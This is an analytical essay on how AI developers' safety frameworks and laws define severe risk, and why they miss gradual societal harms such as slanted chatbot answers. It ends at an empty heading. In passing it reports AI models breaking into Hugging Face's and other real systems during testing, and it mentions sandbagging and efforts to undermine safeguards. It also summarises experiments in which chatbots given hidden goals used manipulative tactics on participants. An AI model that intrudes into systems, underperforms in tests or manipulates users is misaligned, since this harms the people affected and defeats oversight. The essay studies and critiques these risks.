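# Company safety frameworks and the effects of AI chatbots on society at large

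## What a company safety framework is, and what it leaves to other documents

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers have published one. Some of these companies also run chatbots used by a sizeable part of the world's population. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a billion monthly users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that October that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Both figures are the companies' own counts and are now more than a year old.

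A widely used chatbot could do damage by giving one person the help he needs to carry out an attack, or by slightly shifting what a large part of the public believes or does. Developers wrote their safety frameworks with the first kind of harm in mind.

### How a framework works

Company safety frameworks go by different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but most follow a common pattern. METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A developer typically begins with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to a catastrophe, such as a chatbot coaching an amateur through making a pathogen. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which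 it must add safeguards. It then runs evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do, to see how close the model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer has to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and limit what the released version will help with. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

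The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The structure is appealing because it lets a company commit to a response before the danger exists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it would create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and safeguards are then required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject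 the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

In September 2026, OpenAI applied the upper line for the first time, announcing in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was therefore required to put stronger safeguards in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had already said in August that it was rewriting the framework, after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was describing a safety review at each step from research to use by employees to public release, and it gave GPT-6.1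 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

So the frameworks have real consequences, at least at OpenAI. But the decision at each gate depends on what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself. A company could follow this procedure faithfully without ever examining how the product has already affected its users as a whole.

### Where the form came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December and described it as a set of processes for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks.

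The developers borrowed from older fields. The Frontier Model Forum cites nuclear energy, finance and national security, which all separate manageable risks from those that call for exceptional precautions. It also cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. These origins probably explain much of what the frameworks contain. Unlike an explosion or an epidemic, a gradual change in what people believe has no starting date or toll, and people would have to agree on what to count before they could enter it on such a register.

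Governments then helped spread these frameworks. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed voluntary commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized that a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had signed. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, that would name the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company had chosen them. Each also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all.

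The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for "a safety framework focused on severe risks". It addresses societal risks separately, in a list of good practices that also covers cybersecurity and ways for users to recognise AI-generated images. The companies accepted a duty to act on what they found about severe risks, but for societal risks they undertook only to "prioritize research", and the text gives that research no threshold, deadline or consequence for a release.

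Four more companies signed later. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, and its list omitted six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The count depends on what qualifies as a framework, since the Frontier Model Forum had already referred to "more than a dozen" in June. Legislators have since adopted the format too, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with Californian and European law.

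### Three kinds of harm

What "severe" leaves out is easier to see with three cases side by side.

The first is harm to one user. A man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, the answer omits a dangerous interaction, and he ends up in hospital. An investigator with the transcript could connect the harm to that one answer.

The second is a single catastrophic event, in which someone with basic scientific training uses a model to produce a known pathogen and releases it, killing thousands of people. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes almost exactly the ability that would make this possible, which is giving a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

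The third is societal-scale harm, meaning damage to a population or its institutions that arises from many uses together, even if each use looks acceptable. Suppose an assistant has a billion users, and over a year each of them asks whether their country should build more nuclear power stations. The answer is accurate and courteous and gives both sides, but it always begins with the case against, gives that case slightly more room, and ends on the cost. A tester checks the answer for falsehoods, abuse and open advocacy, finds none, and passes it. She would pass the answers to all the other users too, because they are nearly identical. No single user has much to complain about. Any harm would come from the combined effect of the answers, which might tilt public debate slightly further against nuclear power than it would have been without the assistant. Whether such answers would change opinion,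 and by how much, is an empirical question.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two scholars of AI governance, gave an early account of why harms like this escape notice. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they observed that most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using a system unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the bad user or the faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes the environment and incentives that people act under. Harm can then follow even if nobody misuses the technology and every part works as designed.

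Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though they acknowledge that historians still argue about it. Their more recent example is the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which had seemed to be at fault, detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake for reasons that a better camera would not have changed. They feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

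Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the cases apart by asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. Changing the conduct of one user or engineer could greatly reduce the danger from misuse or an accident, but would leave the danger from a structural risk about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where you may learn more from the steepness of the slope than from whatever set the snow moving.

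The slanted answer fits this scheme only in part. As with the railways, nobody intends harm and nothing breaks down. But if the developer never meant its assistant to lean, the lean is an accident in the broad sense, and the developer alone could remove it by retraining the model. The risk is structural in that so many people put the same question to one model that a fault too small to fail a test can matter to a whole electorate. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the categories overlap and adds that a class of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. The term "societal-scale harm" avoids this difficulty because it describes the damage without specifying the cause.

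### What the other documents cover

The developers do not claim that their frameworks cover every harm. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and leaves lesser harms to the rest of the company's safety work. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes the frameworks as an extra layer on top of broader company policies. A few companies set a different scope, such as Cohere and NVIDIA, whose frameworks include unlawful discrimination. Under the usual definition, however, slanted chatbot answers are left to other documents.

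The most likely candidate is the behaviour specification, a developer's description of how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its two main kinds of instruction. Hard rules, which users cannot switch off, forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes, physical injury or breaches of the law. Defaults, which users can change, include truthfulness, objectivity and avoiding sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Users under 18 get extra protection. Most of this concerns harm to the user or to someone the user might hurt.

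The Model Spec rules out politically slanted answers. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it encourages thoughtful replies to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". OpenAI checks its models against the document with a small set of representative test scenarios, chosen to cover as many of its statements as possible. These tests should catch a model that campaigns for a party, but they could easily miss a slight lean on one question among thousands. Even if that question were in the set, the answer would look acceptable to the grader.

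There is also a limit to what anyone can ask of the model. OpenAI notes that it can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows what a user will do with its answer. The company adds that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, since OpenAI would then be judging morality for everyone. This seems right, because a model that adjusted its answers to push public opinion in a healthy direction would be a worse problem than the lean. But it means that the company itself has to weigh the effects on society, and has to do so outside the model's instructions.

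OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the old and new versions philosophically and practically similar. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. The contrast makes less difference to slanted answers than one might expect, because a model of good character can still give them, just as people of good character can be biased without noticing it.

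A usage policy tells customers what they may and may not do with the product, so it deals with misuse. The billion people who asked about nuclear power did not break a rule of this kind. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates covert influence operations. When it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it left the subject to these measures and the Model Spec (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

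A system card is the report of safety test results that a developer publishes with a model. It does not itself address any harm, and it covers only the dangers that the developer chose to test for. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework findings with each major model, and by spring 2025 it had done so for models including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's testers had also asked the assistant the nuclear question, the card would report that the assistant passed.

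OpenAI uses the term "AI resilience" for what the Preparedness Framework and the Model Spec leave out. It describes this as helping society capture the benefits of advanced AI while reducing disruption and emerging risks. The slanted answer would fit under resilience, if it fits anywhere. But as OpenAI describes it, resilience is an aim, with no thresholds for models and no safeguards tied to them.

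## How the frameworks decide which harms count

A danger that a safety framework leaves out has no threshold and cannot delay a release under that framework. OpenAI applies a definition of severe harm and then five criteria to decide which dangers to include in its Preparedness Framework, now in its second version.

### The bar for severe harm

OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

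The definition doesn't require the damage to come from one event, so on its wording alone, small harms across society could together count as a severe harm if enough people suffered them. If a product with a billion users caused one extra death per 200,000 users, 5,000 people would die. If it cost each user $200, the total would be $200 billion.

The slanted answer on nuclear power is harder to fit into OpenAI's definition. If it led a country to build fewer nuclear stations and burn more coal, the air pollution might kill thousands of people over some decades, which would meet the threshold. But someone who thinks nuclear power is dangerous or overpriced would reply that the slant had helped the country, and OpenAI could not count the deaths without taking a side. Many people would object to the slant anyway, because a company's product had changed a national decision without anyone choosing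 that it should. A definition based on deaths, injuries and dollars does not cover that kind of damage.

### Running the slanted answer through the five criteria

OpenAI currently gives its closest monitoring to three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A capability belongs on the list if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed these criteria.

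The slanted answer fits the criteria poorly because they apply to capabilities, and a slant is something a model tends to do rather than something it can do. A more capable model need not be more slanted. However, OpenAI keeps a second list of Research Categories, for capabilities that it wants to study but does not yet track, and two of the entries cover a model's "propensity" as well as its ability. One of them is sandbagging, where a model behaves differently in a safety test than it would in real use. Since OpenAI includes that tendency, it could at least consider including a tendency to give slanted answers.

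A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. The slanted answer has such a pathway. Users become slightly more sceptical of nuclear power, politicians notice, a government cancels some nuclear stations, and coal plants generate the electricity instead. Every link is open to doubt, but the lack of precedent would not rule this harm out, because OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

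The measurability criterion is a bigger obstacle. It requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt tests of a capability that closely track the capability's potential for severe harm. In biology, OpenAI's testers ask about five stages of making a weapon, from first idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. An attacker would need that knowledge, so a high score is informative, though it does not mean that anyone will attack. In cybersecurity, the results can be counted. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reported that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

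A tester could also measure the slant, for instance by counting the words the answer gives to each side. But the count would not measure the harm, because it would be the same whether a thousand people read the answer or a billion, and whether or not they believed it.

OpenAI's testing method makes the slant even harder to find. OpenAI designs its evaluations to show the most that a determined adversary could get out of a model, so testers use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. To study the slant, they would need to test the ordinary product that the public uses. The number of users also has little influence on when OpenAI tests. Its examples of changes that call for a new assessment include releasing a model's weights and adding significant features, but not growth from ten million users to a billion.

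Whether the slant is severe depends on the disputed assumptions about coal and nuclear power, and whether it is net new depends on how one reads the criterion. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if it could not have been achieved at the same scale, for the same cost or by the same actor with the tools of around 2021. Newspapers and television channels were giving slanted accounts of nuclear power long before 2021, and search engines already reached billions of people. But no newspaper could answer each reader's own question, and few countries had one source that so large a share of the public consulted. The slant is probably not net new, though a determined advocate could argue that it is.

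A drift in opinion over several years more clearly fails the speed requirement. The harm must be felt immediately once it occurs, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The drift is not immediate, and it has obvious remedies, since OpenAI can retrain the model and voters can change their minds.

This last step has a weakness, because a remedy is only useful if somebody knows it is needed. Nobody would know that the slant needed one unless someone had measured its effect. OpenAI can therefore leave the slant out both because it lacks a good test and because the damage looks repairable, even though the repair would depend on that test. By the time anyone noticed, the government might have cancelled its power stations, and replacing them could take decades.

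The Research Categories seem better suited to such a risk, because they cover capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. For each one, OpenAI commits to develop the threat model, improve the measurements and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the findings warrant a change to the framework. The five categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None of them concerns gradual effects on the public. Leaving the slanted answer off the tracked list is easier to defend than leaving every risk like it off this one.

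### No third version yet

In August, OpenAI promised to rewrite its framework, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

Judging by its announcements, OpenAI had not released a new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to its page on the April 2025 version. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of continuing a training run. It was still using the old scale on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The posts listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework.

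The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, and Astra reached that level before the update. The expectation was not a binding promise, and the company did announce new safeguards in separate posts.

The changes OpenAI has described so far would widen the framework but would not help with the slanted answer. The August changes concern models that act on their own during training and testing. OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An even-tempered answer about the cost of reactors would trigger none of these checks. A third version of the framework based on this work would probably cover more stages of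 a model's life but still leave out the same gradual harms.

### Google's framework and the threat actor

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities a model would need for each. These abilities become its Critical Capability Levels. The framework gives no figure for how much harm counts as severe.

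Google sorts the levels into two groups. The first, misuse, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The second covers models that speed up AI research or escape human control. A footnote defines misuse as the risk of "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. The person who asks about nuclear power is not a threat actor, and neither is a developer who never noticed the slant. If a hostile employee had planted the same slant on purpose, the case would come much closer to Google's definition, even though the effect on public opinion would be identical.

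The slanted answer does not fit the second group either. Google mentions "structural risks" there, which is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's term for harm without misuse or malfunction. But it mentions them only as something that a model's research abilities might make worse, and a model needs no such abilities to give a slanted answer.

When Google clears a model for release, it assumes that serious harm requires advanced capabilities. If a model reaches none of the capability levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to a serious scenario. This reasoning is sound for pathogens, because a model that cannot explain the laboratory work cannot help much with it. But a mediocre model can give a slanted answer, and the slant matters because of the size of the audience. Google does consider the scale of a release when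 it judges the remaining risk, and notes that small private releases may be much safer than large public ones, but it does this only after a model has reached one of the levels.

Google's framework is more open to slow harms than OpenAI's, under which a slow and repairable harm fails a criterion for tracking. Google acknowledges that harmful manipulation does its damage at a "lower velocity" and that society can defend itself, and it treats both points as reasons against very expensive security. But it still includes manipulation in its framework and recommends the same level of security for it as for biological weapons and cyberattacks. This difference from OpenAI may not last, because Google calls its manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

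Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. So far, the tier covers weapons and the risk that models might undermine human control. Google says it may add other risks as its threat modelling develops, so the tier could later include gradual harms.

### What the law counts

Two laws now stand behind these documents, and they define the danger in very different ways.

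California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

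California's thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, but its law covers only harm from a "single incident", which excludes some harms that OpenAI's definition would include. If a billion people each lost $200 through a year of slightly bad advice, the total loss would be 200 times California's threshold and would still not count. The slanted answer also falls outside the law, because there is no incident and it involves none of the listed conduct.

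California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on other state laws when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleged a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. California defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, even if some suffer more than others. This definition describes widespread harm better than SB 53 does, although Bonta's case concerns a sudden event and a court would still want proof of the damage.

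The EU AI Act is much broader. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the European market, and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The European Commission may consider how many registered users a model has when deciding whether to classify it as a systemic risk.

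Most of this fits the slanted answer well, but the phrase "high-impact capabilities", which the Act ties to the most advanced models, could be read either way. A developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models, because an older and weaker model could be just as slanted. A regulator might reply that people consult and trust the advanced models because they are so capable.

The obligations narrow as they get closer to an actual test. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks under the Act's broad headings, including risks to society as a whole. A developer could assess a slant under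 those headings, but would have to identify it first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, sets out risk tiers for the four named risks. Of these, harmful manipulation is the closest to the slanted answer, but the Code describes it as a "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which hardly fits a slant that nobody planned.

| Document | Entry bar | Risk domains | Gradual harm |
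|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Not tracked if a feasible remedy exists |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with no figure | Weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Covered where a threat actor uses a model to manipulate people |
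| California: SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Excluded unless one incident causes the damage |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant effect on the European market | Four named risks, plus others that the developer identifies | Within the Act's wording, but not named in the Code as a risk of its own |

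### Whether the scope is too narrow

OpenAI's first argument for a narrow framework is that it concentrates attention. When OpenAI announced the second version, it described the framework as a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most. A committee with a short list of risks can study each one properly and can stop a release without weighing dozens of lesser complaints.

Events in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. After OpenAI had evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and while it was dealing with the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it was about to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. Around the same time, Anthropic found that its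 own models had broken into real systems during tests, as Axios reported. A longer list of tracked risks could have distracted the companies from this urgent work.

But while a short list frees up attention, it did not ensure that OpenAI was ready for the risks on it. Cybersecurity had been a tracked category throughout, yet the company still had to tighten its monitoring and isolation after the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that it had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run and test that used tools.

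The second argument for a narrow scope is that a threshold can stop a release only if it can be tested. Without a test, a company could always find that its model fell just short, and outsiders could not show otherwise. This is a serious argument, and it explains why developers are reluctant to write "harm to public debate" into a rule about releases. But the existing thresholds also rest partly on judgement. OpenAI treats its test scores as indications and bases its final decision on all the evidence. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It has also set a threshold for manipulation, though it describes the underlying research as nascent.

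The remaining argument is that other teams deal with the harms the frameworks leave out. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many risks below the severe level, and that it studies bias in its products and their effects on emotional well-being. There is no reason to doubt that this work takes place, but the severe-harm bar sorts risks by size, and a societal-scale harm can be very large. If the slanted answer did lead to thousands of deaths, that severe harm would fall to teams whose work OpenAI describes in terms of lesser harms, and they would have no threshold for deciding when to object to a release.

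One objection to these criteria is that they favour whatever is easy to measure. Mowshowitz raised a related objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* when OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. He accepted that many of the problems need a response from society, but argued that a company has to track risks "long before they become problems", since that is the purpose of preparing. A company that waits for a good test before tracking a danger may start looking too late.

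The complaint is only partly right, because a risk that is hard to measure can still get onto one of OpenAI's lists if the company takes it seriously enough. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though it describes the possible consequences as "hard-to-predict", and it keeps nuclear weapons on its research list even though it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Better measurement also would not be enough to get the slanted answer onto the tracked list. Even if researchers could state exactly how far it had moved public opinion, the criterion on speed and remedy would exclude it, because the harm would still be slow and OpenAI could still repair it by retraining the model.

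Mowshowitz's argument is stronger as a criticism of the research list. Adding a Research Category for effects that build up across many users would not change the bar for stopping a release, and would mainly commit OpenAI to studying the problem and publishing what it could. If the research succeeded and someone proposed a threshold, OpenAI's leaders would then face the difficult decision of how far a chatbot may shift public opinion before they hold it back. They would also need a defensible estimate of what the public would have thought without it.

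## How the frameworks handle persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI once limited how persuasive a model could be. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks.

### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In 2023, OpenAI graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match. It reasoned that changing someone's mind usually takes a good deal of human work, such as a long conversation or a polished podcast, while a model can produce any persuasive content within its ability with almost no human work.

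OpenAI defined a "low" risk model as one about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "medium" risk model matched an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person. OpenAI compared a medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would be useful to political campaigns and scammers. A "high" risk model was as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

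OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a high rating for persuasion would have blocked a release.

The scale's most important step, the comparison with a country-wide change agent, was also its weakest. A tester can compare a model with a newspaper column by showing each to a group of readers, or with an ordinary person by arranging conversations with both. Nobody can run such a test against a change agent, whose influence depends on fame, organisation and timing as well as words. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and said it would refine them.

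OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of the five criteria they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it cited its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for labelling the origin of digital content, and its support for state bills on such labels in Florida and California.

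Labels are a reasonable answer to fake videos because viewers learn from them something they did not know. They help much less when someone is talking to ChatGPT and already knows that a machine is writing the replies. The argument about society is stronger, since OpenAI cannot stop a persuasion campaign from using another company's model. However, OpenAI still tracks cyberattacks, even though it cannot stop attackers from using other companies' models either.

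OpenAI has not said which criteria persuasion failed, which is a bigger problem because outsiders cannot tell what evidence would put it back on the list. OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list in 2025, but it moved them to the Research Categories and explained why. It did neither for persuasion, although it already had a draft scale for it. Mowshowitz's complaint that a company should track risks before they become problems seems fair here.

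### Google's threshold and OpenAI's missing tiers

By contrast, five months later, in September 2025, Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. Google counts only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

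OpenAI's old scale compared the model with human persuaders, whereas Google's level concerns the effect on the audience. Google's approach is closer to what people worry about, because a model could write better than any columnist and still have little effect on how anyone votes. But Google does not say how large a change must be to count as substantial, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether the same experiment shows that a model has reached the level.

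OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The framework sets out three capability tiers for each of cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. Harmful manipulation has its own heading in the same section, but the framework sets no tiers for it and includes only a short paragraph describing the approach as exploratory.

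The gap matters because OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three risks but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation.

OpenAI explains that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. This is plausible for influence operations. The danger comes from many accounts acting together, and each post may look harmless, so testing the model alone cannot show who will use it or how. But investigators looking for coordinated accounts have no reason to read a user's conversation about nuclear power.

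### How Google tests for manipulation

Google has shown that a company can test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India), recruited through online platforms that pay people for small tasks.

The researchers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. A rational persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. A manipulator gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. On this definition, manipulation wrongs its target even if it fails, so they measure both how often the model tries to manipulate people (propensity) and how often people change their minds or behaviour (efficacy).

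Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy experiments, the opinion was about a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented dietary supplements.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. The first group read a set of cards that favoured one side. The second talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side and instructions not to deceive them or make things up. The third talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been alike on average, so later differences between them probably came from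 the cards or the chatbots.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. The researchers recorded a flip if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the cards or chatbot favoured. They also tested whether people would act. Participants in the policy experiments could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group. Those in finance could stake a bonus on their chosen investments, and those in health could give up bonus money for a trial of their supplement. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups and funds were fictitious.

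Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, but readers can also calculate percentages from their counts. The figures for flips include only people who began on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Read cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
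| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots had the most effect in finance, where they changed both opinions and behaviour. In policy, they also changed opinions. About 40 per cent of people agreed to sign a petition after using either chatbot, compared with 34 per cent of those given cards, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. In health, only the chatbot with manipulative instructions reversed more people's opinions than the cards did.

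The cards were one-sided too, so these figures measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading material. A chatbot that did no better than the cards may still have changed many minds. The result in health was probably weak partly because the cards there took the form of reviews by other users and were unusually convincing. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less helpful, perhaps because of Gemini's built-in caution about medical subjects.

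The researchers measured propensity by having another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, vilifying an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the one with only a hidden goal.

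The first chatbot used these tactics more than three times as often, but it was not significantly more successful in the policy experiments. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while vilifying an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory. The automated judge was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57 per cent of a set of harder cases.

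Because a model's use of manipulative tactics is only weakly linked to its success in changing minds, a developer cannot predict that success by scanning the model's replies automatically. The developer has to recruit people for trials, which is slow and expensive, and the results may not transfer from finance to health or from Britain to India. These difficulties give some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring. But Google published results from these methods in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, so human trials can be part of the assessment of a major model.

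The experiments do not establish whether Gemini 3 Pro is close to Google's threshold. The researchers could not ethically expose people to serious harm, so they used small bonuses and invented products. Someone still has to judge what the same influence would do to a person's savings or vote. Google's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Akbulut and colleagues say they looked for low-level harm partly because small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society, but that their one-to-one design only partially addresses effects on society.

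### What makes a chatbot persuasive

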